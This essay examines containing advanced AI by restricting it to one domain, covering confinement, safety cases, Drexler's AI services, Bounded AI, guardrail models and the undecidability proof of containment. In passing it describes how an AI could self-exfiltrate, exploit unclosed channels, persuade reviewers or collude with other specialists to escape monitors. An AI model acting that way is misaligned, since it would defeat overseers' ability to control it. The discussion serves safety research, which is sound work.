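# Containing advanced AI by restricting its domain: assumptions and failure modes

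## What it means to contain an AI by restricting its domain

Domain restriction is a proposal to keep a capable AI system safe by limiting it to one speciality, such as drug design or theorem proving. Developers may make the system as strong as they can within that speciality, but it should lack the knowledge, permission or connections to do harm outside it. Computer scientists have worked since the early 1970s on a simpler version of the problem, which is how to run a program without trusting it. Writers on advanced AI had taken up the problem by the early 1990s.

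The term "drug-design AI" could describe systems with very different safeguards. For example, a system might do nothing but design medicines, and do it better than any human team. A chemist enters the structure of a protein involved in a disease, and the system returns a list of molecules that may bind to it. There are several possible reasons it doesn't also write malicious software or order chemicals on the company's account. It may never have learned how. It may know how, but have instructions to design molecules and refuse everything else. Or it may run on a computer whose only output is the list of molecules.

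### The terms

A domain is the set of tasks and subjects that a system's operators want it to handle. A specialist is strong in one domain and lacks skill or knowledge outside it. A general model, such as the language models behind today's chatbots, has learned from broad data and is competent across many domains.

The border between narrow and general AI is less firm than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, counts AlphaFold 3 and similar predictors of biological molecules as general-purpose AI, because a model trained to predict protein structure also helps with other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing certain peptides. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, treat self-driving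 cars as narrow systems and give chess as their example of a narrow domain. A drug-design system built on a model like AlphaFold is therefore narrow compared with a chatbot but general compared with a chess program. Whether it has stayed within "drug design" depends on how broadly someone has defined that domain.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) defines a domain-specific agent as one with a fixed scope of tasks and access only to the tools for those tasks. This definition restricts only the tasks and tools, so the language model itself may be as general as the one in an open-ended assistant.

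Containment means keeping a system's effects inside limits its operators have set, whatever the system tries to do. One method is isolation, in which the operators cut or narrow the connections between the system and the outside world. A monitor is a person or program that watches the system and can raise an alarm or stop it. Containment and domain restriction overlap, but either can exist without the other. For example, a program that has learned only chess has a restricted domain and little need for containment, while a general model on a locked-down computer is contained even though its knowledge is broad.

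### Where the limit can sit

The drug designer's limit can sit in the model itself, in its instructions or in its surroundings.

If the restriction is in the model itself, the system lacks the knowledge or skill for other work, because its developers either never trained it on other material or later removed what it had learned. This limit remains wherever the model runs, so a thief who copies the model still gets a system that cannot break into a network.

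Limiting a model through its instructions takes far less work. The developers tell a general model to stay within drug design, and they can change that limit in an afternoon. But the model keeps all its other abilities, so safety depends on it following its instructions.

When the limit is in the model's surroundings, containment does not require perfectly restricted knowledge or perfect obedience, because the model has no network connection, no purchasing account and no tool except the one that returns molecules. This limit applies only to one installation and lasts only as long as its operators maintain it.

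*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts such claims slightly differently. It calls a limit "control-based" when it comes from a design choice, such as disabling tools or the network, and "intrinsic" when it comes from the system's assumed inability or its habit of refusing. Grouping inability with refusal hides an important difference for domain restriction. A model that cannot do something must learn it or be taught it before it becomes dangerous, while a model that refuses becomes dangerous the first time it fails to refuse.

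Narrowing a system involves a tradeoff wherever the limit is placed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that a smaller operating scope makes an agent easier to control and less able to cause harm, but also far less general. It recommends the approach for fairly straightforward work, such as customer-service portals and processing insurance claims. Domain restriction, like proposals for powerful specialists such as Bounded AI, has the more ambitious aim of giving up breadth while keeping full strength in one field.

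### From confined programs to contained AI

The oldest work concerns a program's surroundings. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Engineers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it. It was much harder to stop it from passing the data it was given for the job to the service's owner, which Lampson called the confinement problem. He also noted that a leak is worse than an ordinary malfunction because it generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that computes wrongly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

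Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. This would be enough, but he thought it quite impractical because even routine requests to the operating system (then called the "supervisor") count as calls. He therefore relaxed the rule to let a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. The supervisor's designers must then list every channel through which information could leave and block each one. Lampson argued that they could do this, but conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of capping its rate.

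Two other points in his note apply to AI. Confinement, he wrote, is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone imposes when the program runs, so the same drug-design program can be confined on one machine and unconfined on another. He also wrote that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. Programmers could easily arrange that in 1973, but Casper and colleagues note that developers increasingly give AI systems memory, along with tools, outside connections and long-running tasks.

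Lampson's adversary was the program's human owner, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, asked what to do if the adversary were the program itself and it were smarter than its keepers. He divided the answers into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it pursues. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) sets out his categories in a table, then argues that no algorithm can solve containment in general. Capability control consists of boxing (physical or informational containment), stunting (inferior hardware or data), tripwires (triggers that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous) and incentives (a reward that humans control).

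Boxing limits the model's surroundings, stunting limits the model itself, and a tripwire is a monitor that can act without waiting for a person. Telling a model to stay in scope belongs to Bostrom's other category and is close to what he called domesticity, which means teaching an AI to behave within certain constraints. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, records his doubts. A boxed AI must still interact with the world to be useful. It is hard to stunt an AI enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, and a strong AI may infer much from very little information. Domain restriction is meant to avoid the difficulty with stunting by withholding some kinds of competence and leaving one at full strength, which works only if those kinds of competence can be separated.

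Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, turned the discussion towards engineering. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. They defined containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping the developers' observations of it trustworthy during tests. The second requirement was new. They argued that a container must close unintended channels, protect the logs from the system, keep simultaneous experiments apart, let researchers repeat a run exactly and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. It also needs tripwires that the system can neither remove nor inspect in detail. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from every network, helps to close the channels but does not protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware.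 In 2016 they knew of no available software that met all the requirements, but they believed that engineers could build it by layering existing techniques and adding a few new ones.

They were writing about systems whose abilities nobody yet understands, and they noted that testing whether such a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. A specialist system is supposed to reduce this problem because its developers believe they know what it can do.

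### Isolation and monitoring in a safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way a developer might show a regulator that an AI system is safe, using a method borrowed from other safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In the paper's version, the developer estimates the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period, the deployment window, and shows that it is below a threshold such as 0.1%.

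Three of Clymer and colleagues' four types of argument correspond roughly to the three places for a limit. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it will not do so even though it could, for instance because it reliably follows its developer's rules. The fit is imperfect, since Clymer and colleagues class the removal of dangerous knowledge as control, on the grounds that developers have to keep checking that it has not come back. The fourth type, deference, relies on the judgement of AI advisers whom people have reason to believe.

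Isolation and monitoring are control arguments, which assume that some of the systems and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out what those strategies might be and designs harmless stand-in tasks that a system would have to master to carry them out. The developers then fine-tune the system, training it further on a small set of examples of those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability. If it still fails by a wide margin, they have evidence that it cannot get past the restrictions. The argument also assumes that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and run it without the restrictions.

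An isolation argument rests on two claims. The first is that the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels. The second, which is easy to overlook, is that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through those channels. Even a perfectly isolated AI that designs drugs still outputs a list of molecules, which people will go on to synthesise and test. If a harmful compound can pass for a promising medicine, the harm can happen even when every part of the isolation works as designed. Clymer and colleagues consider isolation practical and potentially strong, but doubt that it extends to very capable general systems, since most cognitive work requires contact with the world. A specialist system has an advantage here because designing molecules takes much less contact than running an office.

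A monitoring argument relies on a watchdog, usually a second model, that checks the system's inputs and outputs. The watchdog may block an action before it happens, or it may let actions proceed and shut the system down after a bad one. Shutting down afterwards is enough only if people can repair the damage from the first bad action. Clymer and colleagues also point out that the argument assumes the watchdog is reliable, which the developer must justify separately. Casper and colleagues report that monitoring has since become nearly universal among leading AI systems, but that developers apply it with varying rigour and monitors remain imperfect and open to attack.

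### Five assumptions

The case for a contained specialist depends on five assumptions. A given design may not need all of them, but a developer who drops one usually has to rely more on the others.

1. The domain can be separated from the rest of competence. Drug design already puts this under strain, because a model that predicts which molecules will poison a patient has learned something about poisons. Skills may be harder to separate than facts: Clymer and colleagues suspect that developers could not remove some of the skills useful for evading control without damaging a model's general reasoning. Babcock and colleagues raise a further possibility, that the first system with human-level general intelligence will come as a surprise, out of a design for a narrower range of tasks and in an experiment without the appropriate safeguards.

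2. What the developers left out stays out. A system may pick up missing knowledge from its users, from later training or by inference. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that cannot work out a dangerous procedure at release, and then fills in the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A claim that a system is "knowledge-limited", as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines it, covers what the model can infer as well as what it can look up. That is a great deal to promise about a model whose selling point is that it reasons well.

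3. The isolation has no gaps. Lampson's concession still applies, since confidence in a barrier rests on somebody having thought of every channel. Testers can show that a gap exists by finding it. Their failure to find one is much weaker evidence, particularly if the system is better at searching than they are.

4. The monitor sees trouble in time and works when needed. Recognising trouble and being in working order are separate requirements, and the second gets less attention. A monitor that has stopped working and a monitor with nothing to report can look the same from outside.

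5. None of this changes as the system runs. Operators install updates, add connections and change the tasks, and hardware ages. Clymer and colleagues confine their claims to the deployment window for this reason and would require a fresh assessment to extend it. Even within the window, they want auditors to keep investigating whether the argument holds, and to revoke the certification if new evidence undermines it.

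## Proposals for powerful specialists: from Drexler's AI services to Bounded AI

Writers who propose powerful specialists usually assume that developers will build very capable AI before anyone knows how to make it trustworthy, and that commercial pressure will lead to its use anyway. They try to keep most of the benefit while withholding something from the system, such as knowledge, memory or the freedom to act. All their proposals require competence in one domain to be separable from other competence, but some require a much cleaner separation than others.

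### Distil, specialise, compose

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer K. Eric Drexler deliberately assumed a hard case in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems without obvious limit, nobody can read their inner workings, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. He wanted an interim measure that would buy time and might let people use superintelligent specialists to work on the control problem.

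His first step is to have a capable system rewrite an AI to make it smaller. The product must still be able to learn a broad range of subjects when somebody teaches it, but otherwise the shorter its description, the better. Drexler wrote the operation like this, where MDL stands for minimum description length:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first system rewrites the second, and the metric scores the result on learning ability and compactness. Compression should remove facts, because they take up space and a good learner can reacquire them. Drexler uses vocabulary as an example. However intelligent a system is, it cannot guess the words of a language it has never encountered, because it has no way to know whether to produce Chinese, English or Klingon. Compression should remove most of biology and history for the same reason. It should also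 remove plans for acting on the outside world, because a specific plan has to contain facts about that world.

Drexler expected any remaining knowledge to be in the formal sciences, in which he included mathematics, logic and computer science. This is a concern for anyone relying on containment, because the compact learner could still be good at the kind of reasoning that finds faults in an operating system, even though it would know nothing about any particular one.

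Developers would then copy the learner and teach each copy a separate, audited curriculum, which Drexler called knowledge metering. One copy might learn to prove theorems, and another to solve the linked structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of a hypersonic aircraft, without either learning anything about politics. A second round of compression could remove whatever a specialist did not need for its job, including its ability to learn.

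Operators would start every task from the same saved state, or checkpoint, to limit what a specialist retains. This resembles Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. Drexler also allowed a looser version, in which specialists save finished products such as theorems or circuit designs for later use.

A narrow specialist solves only part of most problems, so the last step is to combine several specialists. In Drexler's engineering example, a "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses requirements with the customer but does none of the engineering. A second program turns the requirements into a formal physical description. Other specialists generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator files the good ones in a catalogue.

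Drexler acknowledged the weak points. He wrote that what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge "may be extraordinarily hard to judge", and that safe specialists could combine into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. He noted that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of means-to-ends reasoning. His approach also depended on timing, since he assumed that developers could distil a system before it became a dangerous adversary, or restart from a harmless checkpoint.

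### Broad knowledge with a bounded task

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) kept these measures but put more weight on limiting what a system does. It described a future of comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform a task and some of them develop new services on request. A typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation program, for instance, receives a text, translates it with a limited amount of computing, returns the translation and stops. Its developers improve it in a separate process, so the program that customers use need not contain the software that trained it.

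Translation was a useful test of whether a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge, because good translators need to know about sport, chemistry and human motives. Drexler pointed to a Google system that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the same number as Google's model for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Its training text was not limited to any subject, yet its task stayed narrow. A developer may therefore be able to restrict a system's task without restricting its knowledge. Drexler added that training for speed and quality reinforces the restriction, because it penalises any computation spent on something else.

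This argument is limited because Drexler claimed only that a well-optimised service will not perform tasks that are both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its job. Optimisation will not remove an ability that helps the job enough to justify the resources it uses, even if someone could also use that ability to cause harm. Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the program does not have to run equipment or wait for results. Drexler left open how many other tasks are like it.

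In a retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although large language models were far from anything he had anticipated. Developers give these models broad knowledge first and a task afterwards, the reverse of his 2015 plan, so a "specialist" built on one usually has a great deal of knowledge that its job does not require.

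### From tools to Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable*, written in March 2025 by Mateusz, a researcher at the AI-strategy organisation Convergence Analysis, proposes a specialist AI that can act for itself within a domain. He contrasts it with "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky put forward in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group. Karnofsky observed that a tool and an agent can both begin by calculating which action would maximise some chosen measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and leaves the decision to a person, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive people, because it has no goal that deception would serve.

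Mateusz groups the objections under three headings. First, agents are more useful than advisers in many fields, so their owners have reason to let them act. Second, the definition of a tool is vague enough that a developer could meet it technically while ignoring its intent. Third, a sufficiently capable system that pursues its user's goals may find that acting on its own would help, and modify itself to do so. Bounded AI accepts much of the first objection and allows the system to act. The system's effects may be large, but they must stay within a chosen domain and obey constraints even there.

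Mateusz describes a space with one dimension for every capability. Some systems in this space are too weak to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence, while others combine capabilities in a way that could cause a catastrophe nobody could interrupt. The "Goldilocks Zone" lies between them, and its systems have spiked profiles, very strong in a few respects and weak in others. He conjectures that people can safely get the main benefits from systems in this zone. Near the upper edge, where operators cannot be sure that a system is weak enough, they must also be able to stop it. That backup works only if harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable.

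A system's specification is a two-by-two table that records how large its effects can get and whether people can interrupt them, inside and outside the domain. The system counts as Bounded AI only if this specification is enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz wants tighter bounds outside the domain, where operators usually have less control.

The test applies to the model together with its tools and monitoring, since tools can add to a model's abilities and monitoring can restrict them. Mateusz warns, however, that such controls work only on a model that lacks the skill to get around them, so the model itself must be limited even on a locked-down computer. Operators must also understand the domain well enough to predict what could go wrong in it. He therefore excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, but not subtasks that people can check.

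He calls a domain high-risk if the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. His examples include self-driving cars, software for life-critical systems, psychotherapy and medical research. In such a domain, the promised benefits encourage people to build very capable systems and to be too optimistic about their safety. Medical research fits awkwardly on this list because his first worked example is also set in that domain.

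### A drug-discovery assistant

Mateusz's assistant searches the scientific literature and the internet, sets up computational searches for promising molecules, and designs and runs laboratory tests. It may test candidates in vitro or on organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs). He warns that a reaction might damage equipment, or that a search that optimizes too hard might find a molecule that scores well on the chosen measure but has disastrous effects as a medicine.

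His four questions might have these answers for the assistant:

| | How large can the effects get? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside drug discovery | A reaction can wreck equipment, and a bad drug can injure patients | Yes, if reviewers catch a bad experiment beforehand and trials reveal a bad drug |
| Outside drug discovery | Very small, provided the assistant cannot copy itself elsewhere or manipulate people | Doubtful, since the laboratory does not control the outside world |

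The safety measures mostly cover the top row. A trustworthy outside party, a person or an automated check that uses no AI, must assess every experiment before it runs. The search favours molecules similar to already-tested drugs, and simulated organs provide a further check. Promising candidates still go through full animal and human trials. These precautions are sensible, but reviewing every experiment slows the work, and staying close to known drugs gives up some of the novelty that would make a laboratory want a superhuman chemist.

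For the bottom row, Mateusz relies largely on forbidding certain capabilities. The assistant must not be good at modelling human psychology and social dynamics, because that skill would help it persuade people. It must also lack the computer engineering skills to replicate or "self-exfiltrate" (copy itself out of its operators' control). It does need to understand the literature, browse competently, use research tools, translate what it finds into chemical search spaces, design experiments, and correct faults while the experiments run.

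The job needs a good part of the forbidden computer engineering. An assistant that runs searches, operates laboratory equipment and fixes faults will probably have to read error messages, write code and work out why a program has failed. Much the same skills would help it move to another machine. Mateusz's example of an assistant built into a computer's operating system has the same difficulty. It requires "general computer-savviness" but forbids the kind that would let the assistant circumvent its safety measures. That rule separates two uses of the same skill, so it is hard to enforce by limiting what a model knows. A laboratory could instead give the assistant a fixed menu of equipment commands and leave the programming to people. The assistant would need less skill, but its safety would depend more on the menu having no loopholes.

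Persuasion is easier to leave out, because persuading people has no effect on whether a molecule binds to a protein. Mateusz points out that training for drug research need not cover politics or society. But the assistant he describes searches the open internet, which is full of both. It also has to explain its experiments to a reviewer who may reject them, and if its developers train it on those decisions, they will teach it what wins approval. Giving it a curated library instead of the open internet, and a standard form for its proposals, would reduce both problems. Psychiatric drugs would remain a hard case, because developing them requires some knowledge of psychology.

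The forbidden list leaves out knowledge of poisons because the job requires it. The list is meant to guard against a system that escapes, and it offers little protection against a person who asks for a dangerous molecule or a reviewer who fails to recognise one. The proposal depends on outside checks to handle those dangers, as it would with a general model.

### Limiting breadth and action

Two other proposals from 2025 do not require such precise control over what a system knows. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Systems with only one of these properties worry him least. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was extremely capable but narrow and easy to control, while a bot that bids in auctions is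 autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he expects that managing them will take major effort.

The drug-discovery assistant belongs in this middle group because it is highly capable and fairly autonomous but not general. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. He also concedes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, which makes it difficult to keep a powerful specialist within its region of his diagram.

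In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) identify three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Their main proposal is "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals of its own.

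Bengio and colleagues also consider specialists that pursue goals. Developers could narrow an agent's intelligence by training it on a limited dataset or distilling it from a generalist, and could restrict its actions to driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. Bengio and colleagues say that these agents "might be operated safely" if their limited capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

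This reduces the risk from the drug assistant's computing skills, because the assistant has few opportunities to use them when it controls a robot that can only move samples between instruments. But the guardrail has to understand chemistry well enough to recognise a dangerous experiment. Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards, so a laboratory that wanted a superhuman specialist would need a second system at least as capable, and would have to trust it.

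### Pressure to widen the domain

The incentive that worried critics of tool AI also applies to specialists. A company with a good drug-discovery assistant has an obvious reason to let it order supplies, and then perhaps negotiate with suppliers. As Aguirre observes, a general system offers a much larger reward, because its owner can try every sector at once instead of choosing one.

Drexler's 2019 answer is that customers want services, and no single service requires every competence. If a company needs something new, a development service can build another specialist, so a general agent adds little. This is a good reply for translation or aircraft design, but a weaker one for an owner who wants one system to make money by any available means. Drexler acknowledged that people might well build such agents and that they would pose particularly difficult problems. His retrospective describes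 a world where dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

Other replies rely on law. Aguirre would impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three of his dangerous properties, and shield developers who can show that a system is weak, narrow or passive. He would also cap the total computation behind any AI output, starting at 10^27 operations, which was more than any developer had used to train a system when he wrote. He allowed that a higher or lower cap might prove justified. Liability seems to suit specialists better than a cap does, since it can reward narrowness directly.

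Any such rule must define "narrow", which brings back the problem of vague boundaries. Mateusz suggests that regulators could require a specification for each high-risk application, stating its domain, its capability limits and how its developers will keep it within them. Drexler doubts that a task always needs a formal definition. Nobody wrote one for translation, where the training data and scoring define the task well enough. The drug assistant would need more than that, because someone would have to decide whether "drug discovery" includes installing software for a new instrument or emailing the author of a paper to ask for unpublished data. Both could plausibly be part of the work, but each gives the assistant a new way to affect the world outside the laboratory.

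### When specialists add up to a generalist

Specialists can be dangerous together even if each stays within its domain. Bengio and colleagues worry that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude. For example, an agent good at persuasion and another good at hacking might together manage an escape that neither could manage alone. They could cooperate without being programmed to, because cooperation might be the best way for each to reach its goals.

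Drexler replies that collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history and can observe one another over many rounds. Developers can instead use many different systems, give them separate information and no memory between tasks, and include critics that have a reason to expose bad answers. One honest critic is enough to stop a scheme that needs every system to take part. This argument is persuasive for the architecture Drexler had in mind, but it is much weaker when a company creates its "chemist", "programmer" and "safety reviewer" by giving different instructions to the same language model. Those specialists have the similarity he warned about, and Bengio and colleagues single out copies of one system as a particularly important case because they are likely to share goals.

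Preventing collusion also doesn't stop people from connecting the specialists on purpose. Drexler intended his services to add up to general ability. He wrote that the "C" in CAIS, his abbreviation for comprehensive AI services, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. Aguirre likewise accepts a composite system that is both general and highly capable, provided that none of its components comes close to AGI and people keep strict control of the whole. In both designs, safety depends heavily on the connections between the parts. Engineers can inspect these connections and restrict what passes through them, which is an advantage over a single opaque model. But showing that each specialist is safe does little to show that the system is safe, and people have to reassess the whole system whenever they add a part.

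Mateusz describes an extreme version of a restricted connection, "Sumerian Containment", in which developers would train a scientist AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker "reporter" would translate its answers into English only if they concerned medical research. The scientist could not address its operators directly, and if it escaped, any sudden appearance of Sumerian online would give it away. Mateusz does not treat the idea as necessarily serious, but it shows how a domain limit can be placed between two systems, even when the stronger one has abilities well beyond the domain. The limit then depends on how well the reporter judges what counts as medical research, and the reporter is by design the less capable system.

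### Whether strong reasoning stays narrow

The most basic objection is that a system cannot reason brilliantly about one subject without becoming good at reasoning in general. Bengio and colleagues give this view some support. They say there is a scientific reason the leading systems are generalists, which is that learning about many fields lets a model reason by analogy between them. Aguirre notes that even driving, nominally a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough to be safe. One reader of Mateusz's essay commented that, at the current level of understanding, it seems hard to get excellent reasoning in a narrow domain without general reasoning.

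Some evidence points the other way. AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well, and Aguirre reports that it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues point out that narrow systems can outperform powerful generalists in their own fields, and propose using a safe generalist to write training data for a specialist that never learns persuasion or hacking. Mateusz draws an analogy with people, who tend to do well on many kinds of mental test if they do well on one, but can have conditions such as dyslexia or dyscalculia that impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact. He is unsure how far the analogy applies to AI, and experiments on training narrow models are a better guide.

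His other evidence reflects the state of AI in early 2025, when he wrote that language models had so far had a limited effect on the economy and helped only marginally in a few fields, such as coding. Adapting a model to a new job still took a lot of human work, which he saw as a sign that general knowledge does not bring mastery of every domain. By 2026, as Casper and colleagues note, developers were increasingly giving AI systems the tools, outside connections and long-running tasks that make such adaptation easier.

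Mateusz himself warned that this barrier might fall once models could fit themselves into existing systems with little human help. He also noted that their abilities were uneven. OpenAI's o1 model could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly, even when someone taught it the game in the conversation. A bounded specialist must be weak in particular areas, but nobody chose where these models would be weak, and the next model may not have the same weaknesses. Mateusz leaves open how long the weaknesses a bounded specialist needs would last.

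Drexler's distinction between reasoning and knowledge offers a partial solution. A system may excel at general reasoning and still lack the facts needed for a particular harmful act. He wrote in 2019 that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowing physics but no language. Missing knowledge is a plausible safeguard for a theorem prover that receives only formal statements and returns only proofs. But the drug-discovery assistant can look up whatever its developers left out, so restricting its library would probably improve safety more than removing facts from the model.

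## A proof that containment cannot be decided in general, and what it leaves open

Every proposal for a powerful specialist relies on a check, such as a reviewer, a guardrail model or a test, to decide whether the system may go ahead. Alfonseca and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no such check can be perfect for every possible program. They posted a first version in 2016, but the press took it up only after a journal published it in January 2021. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of the researchers, said in its announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible", which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

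### The halting problem

The proof builds on a 1936 result by Alan Turing. Some programs finish, such as one that prints a single line, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards with no stopping rule. A programmer can often, but not always, tell which will happen by reading the code.

Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program halts only if the conjecture is false. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, and the conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) used it as an example. Running the program doesn't settle whether it halts, because if it has not stopped after a year, it might still stop a minute later.

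The halting problem is to find one algorithm that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then loops forever if the algorithm predicts that it will halt and halts if the algorithm predicts that it will run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets every case right, although many individual cases may still be easy.

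### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. For a superintelligence, D could be as complex as the state of the world. Control(R, D) uses that answer to block the program if it is harmful and allow it if it is not. The proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

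1. Suppose that Harm exists and is correct for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes, in isolation from the world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, once T has finished, does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T halts. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and harms nobody.
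5. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts.
6. This works for any T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

If T is the Goldbach program, for example, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

Control cannot work without Harm, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable". This last step also assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. If a machine will run whatever code it receives, and that code can trigger the harmful action, then working out which inputs are dangerous for that one machine is as hard as deciding whether any given program is harmful.

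In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, not just to harm. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applied the halting problem to machine ethics before Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to containment.

The limit is one-sided, as Pérez-Acle shows with a program that must never perform one forbidden operation. Seeing the program perform it proves that the program is unsafe. But no amount of watching can clear every safe program, because the next step might be the forbidden one. Synced (2021), a technology news site, quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, as saying that in practice an operator could not tell whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI.

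### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

A perfect Harm function has to correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, and always finish. Control has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The proof relies on all of these requirements, but a developer may not need them all. For example, a Control function that blocked every program would be useless, but it would contain any AI perfectly.

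The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected to the popular reading a month after publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a particular program, and have done so for software as complex as an operating system. CSER added that even a system that is predictable in principle may have consequences nobody foresees, which it considered a great potential source of risk.

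Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote *The AGI Containment Problem*, is far more pessimistic about AI but agrees about the theorem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs". He accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be fully verified from its source code.

Yampolskiy doubts that this exception will help with advanced AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that people design their own AI systems and do not have to control a machine that arrives from outer space. Yampolskiy replies that in practice they will probably face something like an arbitrary machine, because few developers put safety first. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, and its safety workshop draws perhaps 100, or about 1%. He calculates that even if safety researchers are ten times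 as productive as others, there is at most a 9% chance that one of them builds the first general AI.

This estimate is weak evidence, since attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to how a company will build its most important system. It also changes the meaning of "arbitrary". A carelessly built AI is still one particular program, and the theorem does not show that anyone would fail to verify it. A better argument for Yampolskiy is that developers train modern models instead of writing out their rules, so even a careful developer ends up with a program that is very hard to read. That makes verification difficult, but the difficulty is practical and could shrink as tools improve.

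### Refusing whatever is unproven

Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that the best anyone can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. But a checker that may refuse programs can make all its errors on the safe side. Pérez-Acle expresses this as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

where P is the set of all safe programs, O is the set that the operators are obliged to admit, and A is the set that the checker does admit. The checker needs to admit everything in O and nothing outside P. It may turn away any other safe program, so it never has to find the exact border between safe and unsafe. Some operating systems already use a checker of this kind, called eBPF, which admits an extension to the system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to arrive with a proof that the checker can verify.

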